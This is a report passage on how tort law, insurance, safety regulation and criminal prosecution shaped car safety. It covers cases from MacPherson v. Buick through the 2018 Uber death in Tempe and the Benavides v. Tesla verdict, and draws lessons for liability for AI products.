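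Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court widened the exception for dangerous products until little was left of the rule that makers owed care only to their direct buyers. He reasoned that a product is dangerous if it is likely to injure people when carelessly made. If the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use such a product without testing it again, it owes them care too. MacPherson still had to prove negligence, but he no longer needed a contract with Buick. Other states gradually adopted the same rule.

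Carmakers then tried to limit their liability in the small print. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a woman was hurt when the steering of her new Plymouth failed, and the sales form her husband had signed promised only to replace defective parts. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit. Courts may also refuse to enforce terms of service that shift responsibility away from AI developers when a consumer is injured, though they are much more willing to enforce such terms between businesses when the only loss is financial.

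These cases concerned defects that cause crashes. Until the late 1960s, courts had not settled whether a carmaker also had to protect people during a crash that was somebody else's fault. In 1966 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that carmakers had no such duty, because collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later another federal appeals court disagreed, in *Larsen v. General Motors*. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering column back into his head. The court reasoned that carmakers know many of their cars will crash, so they must take reasonable care to avoid designs that make the injuries unreasonably worse. The carmaker owes compensation only for the extra injury its design caused.

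Most American courts came to accept this duty of crashworthy design. It matters for AI because it rejects the common defence that the developer built the product for proper use and somebody else misused it. *Larsen* suggests that the developer should have designed for misuse that is common and predictable.

Cars also changed the law. In her summary of *When Cars Crash* (2018), published on Legal History Blog as *Engstrom on Cars and Torts* (2018), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom argues that motor vehicles have killed some 3.5 million Americans and that these deaths transformed tort law. John Goldberg, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, largely agrees. But he thinks that because most tort claims come from crashes, scholars began to treat tort law as a system for managing accidents, although it also covers fraud, defamation and battery. People who compare AI with cars risk the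 same mistake. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person has defamed that person, and car-accident law offers almost no guidance on defamation.

### Insurance and the no-fault experiment

Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927. New York followed only in 1956, and most other states later still. Legislators mainly wanted to make sure victims got paid. Economists worry that insurance makes roads less safe through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the cost.

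In the 1970s about a third of the states tried to take most road injuries out of the courts by adopting no-fault insurance. Under these schemes, injured drivers claim medical bills and lost wages from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash. In exchange they give up the right to sue for pain and suffering except in serious cases, which generally include death and permanent disfigurement. Massachusetts introduced the first such scheme in 1971.

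The no-fault movement soon stalled. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* found that premiums and claim costs rose faster in no-fault states than elsewhere, mostly because of medical costs. No state ever adopted a pure scheme that abolished accident lawsuits altogether (Engstrom 2011, *Sunlight and Settlement Mills*), and several states repealed their limited versions.

No-fault still changed the law in states that never adopted it. Most states had once denied compensation to any victim who was even slightly careless. According to Engstrom, insurers stopped fighting to keep that rule because a fairer system of lawsuits would weaken the case for no-fault. The states that kept lawsuits also achieved much of what no-fault promised through quick, routine settlements, which Gifford (2018), in *Steam Locomotives, Autonomous Vehicles, and Accident Compensation*, compares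 to a no-fault system.

The experiment also let researchers measure how liability affects road deaths. If fear of a lawsuit makes people drive carefully, deaths should rise when a state limits lawsuits. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) tested this using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. It estimated that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. NBER's plain-language summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the increase closer to 10 percent.

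They also found that deaths rose as more drivers became insured. A simple comparison could mislead, because people may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used instrumental variables, a method that here relies on changes in insurance caused by changes in the law. It gives the right answer only if states did not pass those laws for reasons connected with road deaths, which is hard to be sure of. A later study of the states from 1982 to 2006, *On the Road Again*, found higher death rates where states required drivers to buy more cover, though states might also raise their minimums because crashes are getting worse.

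Cohen and Dehejia's result is probably the best evidence that liability saves lives on the road, but it is contested. In 2001, David Loughran of RAND compared states with and without no-fault and found no clear effect on fatal accidents. If the 6 percent figure is right, it could understate the full effect of liability, because no-fault removed only part of that liability. Families of people killed could generally still sue, as could people with claims against carmakers. But the full effect would have to be many times larger than 6 percent to account for much of a 79 percent fall. The findings on insurance also suggest that it is hard to get both compensation and deterrence from one rule, because the insurance that pays victims seems to make drivers a little less careful.

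### Federal standards and what they added

In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the Corvair, the model Erling Larsen drove. According to ABC 17 News, Nader also blamed the government for rules so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. The following year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let a federal agency set binding standards for new cars and required carmakers to notify owners of safety defects. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, so no official approves a model before it goes on sale. In a campaign group's *Statement on the 50th Anniversary of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Joan Claybrook, who later ran NHTSA, says Congress had seen how little "toothless voluntary agreements" achieved.

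From January 1968, the standards required steering columns that would not spear the driver in a frontal crash. That March, the court in *Larsen* ruled for the plaintiff, who had sued over the same danger. Some carmakers had already fitted collapsible columns to their 1967 models. It is very hard to say whether the coming rule, the lawsuits, Nader's book or their own engineers led them to do so.

The law professor Kyle Logue gives a reason to doubt that lawsuits alone would have been enough. In an article for the Cato Institute, he describes carmakers' liability as mostly based on negligence. Under such a rule, a carmaker doesn't pay for crashes that drivers cause in reasonably designed cars, which account for most crashes. It therefore has limited financial reason to develop safety equipment beyond what a court would call reasonable.

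Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated that vehicle safety devices had saved 613,501 lives by 2012. The total combines separate estimates for nearly every device introduced since about 1960. Suppose, for example, that 550 people wearing seat belts die in one year, and earlier studies have shown that belts prevent 45 percent of deaths in such crashes. Without belts, 1,000 would have died, so the estimate for that year is 450 lives saved. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the total, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. For 1968 to 2019, NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a total of more than 860,000 lives saved.

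Carmakers fitted some of the equipment before any rule required it, so regulation can't be credited with all of these lives. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (the federal standards), Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) valued the benefits of safety equipment from 1968 to 2019 at 17.3 trillion dollars, against costs of just over 1 trillion. They attributed 63 percent of the benefits to the standards and 37 percent to what carmakers did voluntarily. The voluntary share includes anything carmakers did for fear of lawsuits, to please customers or in anticipation of a rule. Lawsuits might eventually have forced some of the changes behind the 63 percent, so that share isn't purely the regulator's work either.

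Kahane's figures also imply that most of the fall in the death rate since 1960 came from something other than the equipment. He estimated that the equipment saved about 27,600 lives in 2012, when about 33,800 people died. Without it, the death rate that year would have been about 2.1 per 100 million miles instead of 1.1, still far below the 1960 rate of 5.1.

Better roads are one likely reason driving became safer. The death rate on interstate highways is roughly half the national average, and the country built most interstates between the late 1950s and the 1980s. States also cracked down on drunk driving. The share of traffic deaths in crashes involving a drunk driver fell from about 48 percent in 1982 to about 30 percent.

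Better medical care also reduced deaths, but it cannot explain most of the change, at least in the 1990s. If it had been the main cause, deaths would have fallen much faster than crashes. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, deaths per mile fell by somewhat more than a quarter between 1990 and 2000, while crashes and injuries per mile each fell by 23 percent. Medical care could still prevent more deaths. NHTSA now supports programmes that give patients blood transfusions before they reach hospital, and says that these cut deaths among trauma patients with severe bleeding by 37 percent.

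### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the federal standards had saved no lives. A driver with a seat belt and a padded dashboard is less likely to be badly hurt in a crash, and so may drive faster or pay less attention. Kahane's method could miss this effect, because it estimates how many people survive a given set of crashes and does not test whether the equipment leads to more crashes.

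Peltzman estimated how death rates from 1947 to 1965 depended on income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors. He then used the result to predict how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. Engineering studies implied that the new equipment should have greatly reduced deaths, but the actual total was close to his prediction. Fewer people died inside cars than he predicted, and more pedestrians died, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks.

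The weakness of this method is that its result depends entirely on the prediction. A few years of data are limited evidence, and if something else was pushing deaths up in the late 1960s, it would hide a real benefit.

Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported that state laws requiring people to wear seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, and they found no significant sign of riskier driving. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering reached a result closer to Peltzman's in 2006. They studied individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on crashes or injuries, apparently because drivers used the extra safety to travel faster.

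Two of the same economists got a very different result for newer equipment. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024) compared versions of car models with and without driver-assistance technology, such as automatic braking. They found that the technology cut accidents overall by more than half and fatal accidents by nearly two thirds. These figures come from real accidents, so they already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took, though people who pay for better-equipped versions may also be more careful drivers. The three economists nevertheless oppose making the technology compulsory, because buyers already know about it and can choose it. Their argument leaves out pedestrians, who cannot choose whether the cars around them have it.

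Peltzman was probably wrong about the size of the effect but right that people respond to safety equipment. AI users may respond in the same way, giving an AI agent more access and checking its work less if they know it has a good safety filter.

### Thirty years to the airbag

The history of the airbag shows how much the institutions depended on one another. Regulators first proposed requiring airbags or something equivalent in 1969. Jameson Wetmore's study, introduced in a 2015 post on Legal History Blog, covers the many alternatives that people tried in the 1970s, including cars that would not start until the occupants buckled up. Drivers hated that idea so much that Congress banned any such requirement in 1974.

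In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The insurer State Farm, which would have paid for fewer injuries under the rule, sued. Two years later the Supreme Court held that the administration had not given a good enough reason for cancelling it. The administration brought the rule back in 1984, but promised to drop it if enough states made people wear seat belts. New York passed the first such law that year, 16 years after belts became compulsory equipment, and most states followed. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

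Here an insurer went to court to make a regulator act, and the regulator then gave states a reason to pass laws that police could enforce. Seat belt use rose from about 14 percent of people in the early 1980s to about 90 percent. Crediting liability or regulation alone for this success would be misleading.

Lawsuits sometimes expose dangers that regulators miss. After Brooke Melton died in her Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued General Motors. According to Engstrom, their lawyer discovered that a heavy key chain could turn off the ignition while the car was moving, which disabled the power steering, the brakes and the airbags. Some GM engineers had known about the faulty switch. NHTSA had seen data suggesting that airbags in Cobalts were failing, but had not acted. The suit led to a large fine and a compensation scheme for other victims. GM also recalled millions of cars, which protected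 drivers who had never thought of suing. The case supports Sacks's worry about letting official approval shield companies from lawsuits, but the Meltons' lawyer found the danger only after their daughter had died.

These institutions also had an enormous number of accidents to learn from. Since 1975 a federal census has recorded every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. Suppose a new device prevents one in ten deaths in a group of cars that would otherwise have 1,000 deaths a year. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, its square root, through chance alone, so a drop of 100 stands out within a year. If the cars would otherwise have only 10 deaths a year, the device prevents one, while chance typically changes the count by about 3. Researchers would then need about a century of data to be equally sure that the device worked.

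Some AI failures, such as wrong invoices or bad medical advice, could be counted in this way if companies had to report them, but a failure that happens once and costs billions could not. One advantage AI has over cars is that a repair can reach every copy of a model in a day. Simons and colleagues note that most of the lives saved in any year are saved by cars sold in earlier years, because a new standard takes full effect only after old cars wear out.

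## The 2018 Uber death in Arizona: who faced criminal charges

Lawsuits and safety standards changed how carmakers built cars, mostly without anyone risking prison. Criminal law is harder to apply to a company because it usually requires a person whose conduct and state of mind a court can examine. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian for the first time. Prosecutors charged the employee in the driver's seat but not Uber, which had written the software and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

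### What the car detected

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo on a test route, was approaching at 44 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

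The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software then classified her several times and never correctly.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | None, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | None, then along the next lane |
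| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its human operators to watch for people doing so.

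The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to give the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over. No alert sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and by then hard braking could not. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and started to slow down gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

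The pause had a sensible purpose, because a car that brakes hard for imaginary hazards is likely to be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber car. But Uber also switched off the backup, the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

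Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car's own braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the standard car on a closed course and also found that it would have missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed greatly before hitting it. Uber solved the interference problem within nine months by changing the frequency of its radars.

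### What Vasquez and Uber were doing

Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that Vasquez's personal phone had been playing the talent show *The Voice* throughout the trip.

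Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), argued in *Demand For Dismissal* that she was only listening to the show, which they said Uber permitted. They said her personal phone was on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work phone near her knee because Uber required her to follow messages on it. No jury tested this account, and it differs from what Vasquez told the NTSB. She said her work phone was on the passenger seat and she had been using the tablet mounted on the dashboard, but the tablet recorded no such use. If her lawyers were right, she still wasn't watching the road, but she had looked away to do something Uber required.

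Uber had also made her job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), some staff heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, though Uber denies that cost was a factor. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to urge them to bring back the second operator.

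The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and nobody whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. The company had few safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. This tendency grows as the machine becomes more reliable, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times.

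The board nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine. In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the report, Marc Green finds this ranking inexplicable because the board had explained why an operator in her position would lose vigilance. The ranking had no direct legal effect, because the NTSB does not assign blame and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

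### A settlement in ten days, a plea after five years

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. The daughter told Wired that the sum was in the low millions. Uber later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Because of these settlements, no court decided how to divide responsibility among Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg. In February 2019 the family filed a $10 million complaint against the city of Tempe for failing to make the area safe for pedestrians, according to KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian* (2020).

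The criminal case took much longer. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they asked neighbouring Yavapai County to decide whether to bring charges. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Since Maricopa no longer had a conflict of interest once Uber was out of the case, Polk sent the file back and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

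A Maricopa grand jury indicted Vasquez in late August 2020 on one count of negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty on 15 September, and the court released her with an ankle monitor, as the Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Grand Jury Indicts Backup Driver In Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash* (2020) reported. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The minimum rises to four years under Arizona's sentencing law if the prosecution proves the offence was "dangerous".

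On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Admitting to it is in one respect more serious than admitting to negligent homicide, because a reckless person knows of the risk. But endangerment does not require the prosecution to prove that she caused the death, and pleading guilty to it kept her out of prison.

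### Why prosecutors could charge her more easily than Uber

Polk's letter does not give the reasons for clearing Uber. One is probably that the law already said how a driver should behave. Negligent homicide can apply to anyone in Arizona, but a jury deciding whether Vasquez had fallen far below reasonable care could have looked to rules written for drivers, which required due care to avoid pedestrians and banned watching video at the wheel. Allister Adel, then Maricopa's county attorney, presented the case as one of distracted driving. It was arguable whether someone is "driving" while software steers, but the plea meant the courts did not have to decide.

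Arizona had almost no equivalent rules for Uber. The governor's 2015 order on automated vehicles required that somebody be able to direct the car if necessary. It did not require companies to submit a safety plan or apply for permission to test.

The evidence against Vasquez was also unusually simple, because a video showed one person looking away for five seconds. Uber's failures were spread across the company. Some engineers programmed the braking pause, others switched off Volvo's system, managers removed the second operator, and supervisors did not watch the recordings. Each decision had an explanation, and perhaps nobody understood how dangerous the decisions were together.

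American law does allow companies to be convicted of crimes. In federal cases, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. That rule is hard to apply to the Tempe crash, because the employee most clearly at fault was Vasquez, and Uber gained nothing from her looking away. Arizona's statute is narrower for most felonies. A director or senior manager must have taken part in the criminal conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it, unless the crime consists of failing to perform a specific legal duty, and Arizona had given Uber very few such duties.

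The lack of a single guilty mind does not fully explain the outcome, because negligent homicide does not require the offender to have noticed the danger. A senior manager who should have seen that a lone, unsupervised operator would stop watching could in principle have been guilty of it. Miller's email would have helped show that the risk was obvious. A prosecutor would still have had to prove that the manager's failure was gross, at a time when there was no settled standard for testing such cars, and that it caused the death despite Vasquez's own lapse. The case would have been hard to win, but it is not obvious that there was "no basis" for it.

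### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish had already described this pattern in a paper first posted in April 2016, almost two years before the crash, which introduced the term "moral crumple zone". The published version, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), uses the term for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

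Vasquez's lawyer made a similar argument at her sentencing. He told the judge that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, it was "not a question of if but when" somebody would be hurt. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

Brady's reply is strong. Uber had trained Vasquez for three weeks, told her not to use a phone, and paid her to watch the road. She could have stopped the car by braking, so her control was limited mainly by her attention. Complacency explains why an operator's mind might wander after 70 uneventful trips, but it is a weaker excuse if she was watching a television show, as the prosecution maintained. Some of her fellow operators judged her more harshly than the court did. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photograph from his car, told Wired that what she did was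 far worse than what he had done.

None of this helps Uber. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule even though it rarely checked, so many more were probably doing the same. Inattentive operators are as predictable as the collision in *Larsen*, and Uber should have designed its tests to account for them. Prosecuting Vasquez was defensible, but it did little about the decisions that had made her the last safeguard. The threat of prison may stop operators from watching television, but it cannot make them good at monitoring an uneventful road for hours.

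Companies that use AI agents could easily put an employee in Vasquez's position. Suppose a bank requires an employee to approve every payment an agent proposes, however fast the proposals come. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the bank has a record of the employee clicking "approve", which is almost as clear as the video showing where Vasquez was looking. The record is much weaker evidence of whether anyone could have checked the payments properly at that pace.

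### The Pinto trial

Prosecutors in Indiana had once taken the opposite approach and pursued the manufacturer. On 10 August 1978, a van driver looked down for a cigarette and ran into the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto near Goshen. The Pinto caught fire, and the three teenagers in it, Judy and Lyn Ulrich and their cousin Donna, died. The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, concentrated on Ford, and a grand jury indicted the company on three counts of reckless homicide.

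The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could push it against the bolts of the axle housing and puncture it. Ford had designed and sold the car before the relevant Indiana law took effect on 1 July 1978, so the jury could not convict it for the design alone. The jury had to decide whether Ford had been reckless, meaning that it consciously and unjustifiably disregarded the danger, in failing to warn owners or repair their cars during the 41 days between that date and the crash.

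This helped Ford a great deal. It had announced a recall of 1.5 million cars that June, under pressure from NHTSA, and could argue that it was contacting owners as quickly as possible. The Ulrich family's notice arrived only after the crash. The judge also kept out most of Ford's internal documents, many of which concerned other model years. Ford's lawyers argued that the 1973 Pinto was about as safe as other small cars and had met the federal standards of its time. They also said the van was going about 50 miles an hour faster than the Pinto when it hit, and that no small car would have survived such a crash. Two hospital workers supported this by testifying that Judy Ulrich had said before she died that her car was stopped. On 13 March 1980, after four days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Ford.

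Ford reportedly spent about a million dollars on its defence, while the prosecution, which relied on volunteers, spent roughly 20,000. If convicted in Indiana, Ford would have faced at most 30,000 dollars in fines. Two years earlier, a civil jury in California had ordered Ford to pay 125 million dollars in punitive damages, money awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter, to a boy badly burned in another Pinto. The judge cut the sum to 3.5 million, still more than a hundred times the largest fine Indiana could have imposed.

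### Convicting a company for a design decision

In both cases a careless person contributed to the death, so the company could blame someone else. Ford also had to weigh safety against cost and space, and Uber had to weigh missed hazards against false alarms. Tort law expects companies to make such trade-offs, and the Hand formula describes how. But a prosecutor has to show that the company's choice was bad enough to be a crime, and the company can usually find engineers who would have made the same choice.

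Written analysis makes this worse, because a prosecutor can use a cost-benefit calculation against a company just as a plaintiff can use a candid warning. Ford became notorious for a memo that compared the $137 million cost of preventing fuel leaks with $49.5 million in benefits, valuing each life saved at about $200,000. The memo was in fact written for regulators and dealt with rollovers across the whole American car industry. A law that punishes only conscious disregard therefore gives companies some reason not to examine risks too carefully. Britain has tried to solve part of the problem with offences aimed at companies themselves, which this report covers later with British traffic law.

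American prosecutors have done better when a company neglected equipment it had a clear duty to maintain. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a worn hook on one of its power lines broke and started a wildfire. Prosecutors have had less success when the problem was software design. Flight-control software contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive the regulator about the software, but not with the deaths. A judge dismissed that case in November 2025 at the government's request.

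The NTSB's recommendations for Arizona would have made a future prosecution easier, although that was not their purpose. The board wanted companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and wanted experts to review it before testing began. If Uber had promised in such a plan to keep two people in each car and then quietly removed one, a prosecutor could have pointed to the broken commitment and probably to the manager who broke it.

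## Benavides v. Tesla: dividing damages between a driver and a manufacturer

Because Uber settled, no court divided responsibility for Herzberg's death between the operator, who looked away, and Uber, which relied on her to watch the road. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility in a similar case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. It found the driver twice as responsible as Tesla, but its verdict still left Tesla owing about $243 million.

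### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steered within the lane and controlled the speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on this kind of road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. The automatic steering stayed on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

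McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear.

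The order also contains two facts unfavorable to Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and never engaged its emergency brakes. McGee also had 23 "strikeouts" in three months of owning the car, in which Autopilot shut itself off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's systems recorded this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

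### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

Fortune (2025) reported that Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued McGee separately and settled with him. They took two product liability claims against Tesla to trial, one for defective design and one for inadequate warnings.

To decide whether a design is defective, Florida courts ask about reasonable alternatives, as most states do, but they also ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The plaintiffs pointed to three faults:

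- Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla could have blocked it there by geofencing, which means restricting a feature to mapped areas.
- The car checked for hands on the wheel and had no camera to check where the driver was looking.
- The emergency braking and collision warning did not respond to the Tahoe.

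On the warnings, Tesla argued that nobody needs to be told to watch the road. Bloom thought the jury instead had to consider whether it was obvious that drivers could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She found that reasonable people could disagree, given the product's name and what Tesla had said about it.

### Tesla's case that McGee alone was responsible

Tesla (2025) gave its fullest defence in a motion asking Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped, especially with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Of the more than 70 models with comparable driver assistance, only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, used geofencing. Emergency braking systems of the time were designed to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. Making them react to objects beside the road would have caused more braking for imaginary hazards,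 the same problem Uber's engineers had tried to solve with their one-second pause.

Tesla also said that any safety feature, "from the seatbelt on up", may embolden a reckless driver. This is Peltzman's argument about safer cars, used as a defence. *Larsen* suggests in reply that a company must design for misuse it can predict. Tesla had 23 records of this driver's misuse.

Causation was the weaker part of the plaintiffs' case. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have put the phone down if Autopilot had been unavailable. Bloom let the case proceed because Florida law allows an injury to have several legal causes if each was substantial. McGee had testified that he expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle, so a jury could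 conclude that Autopilot's design had made him complacent.

### The verdict

The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million combined and Angulo's own losses at $70 million. Tesla's motion lists the amounts in the court's judgment.

| | Total loss ($ million) | Tesla's 33% ($ million) |
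|---|---|---|
| One parent | 35 | 11.55 |
| The other parent | 24 | 7.92 |
| Angulo | 70 | 23.10 |
| All compensation | 129 | 42.57 |
| Punitive damages | | 200.00 |
| Tesla owes | | 242.57 |

Some headlines put the total at $329 million, wrongly adding the punitive damages to the whole $129 million. McGee's 67 percent comes to $86.43 million, but he was not a defendant at this trial, and the plaintiffs get only what he paid in the settlement. In Florida, each wrongdoer generally pays only its own percentage. Some other states still have joint and several liability. Under that rule, the plaintiffs could collect the full $129 million from Tesla, which could then recover what it could from McGee. The rule can matter more to victims than the percentages because most drivers, unlike a carmaker, cannot pay such large damages.

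Punitive damages are more than four fifths of what Tesla owes. In cases against carmakers, Florida allows them only for "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", which the plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than the usual civil one but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jury therefore decided that Tesla's conduct was about as bad as manslaughter, although the penalty was only financial.

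In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, reasoning that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because the *Benavides* plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

### The appeal

Bloom's refusal to set aside the verdict became public on 20 February 2026. Electrek (2026) reported that she ruled the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

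Even if the courts uphold the finding of liability, they could reduce the punitive award substantially. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded. The cap is $127.71 million if it is calculated from Tesla's share of the compensation, but $387 million, well above the jury's $200 million punitive award, if it is calculated from the plaintiffs' whole loss. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to $42.57 million, the same amount as the compensation it owes.

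The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the lower cap, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (Kuai Keji, 2026). The site also reports that a Florida bill to limit carmakers' liability for driver assistance stalled in March.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which an insurers' association and two other groups joined, warns that companies will abandon safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for leaving out others. The braking claim could well have this effect, since a carmaker that offered no emergency braking would not have faced a claim about hazards its system didn't brake for. The warning is less convincing for geofencing, because Tesla had already decided which roads suited Autopilot and had said so in the manual.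 The plaintiffs were asking Tesla to enforce its own limit.

### Comparing a careless person with a defective product

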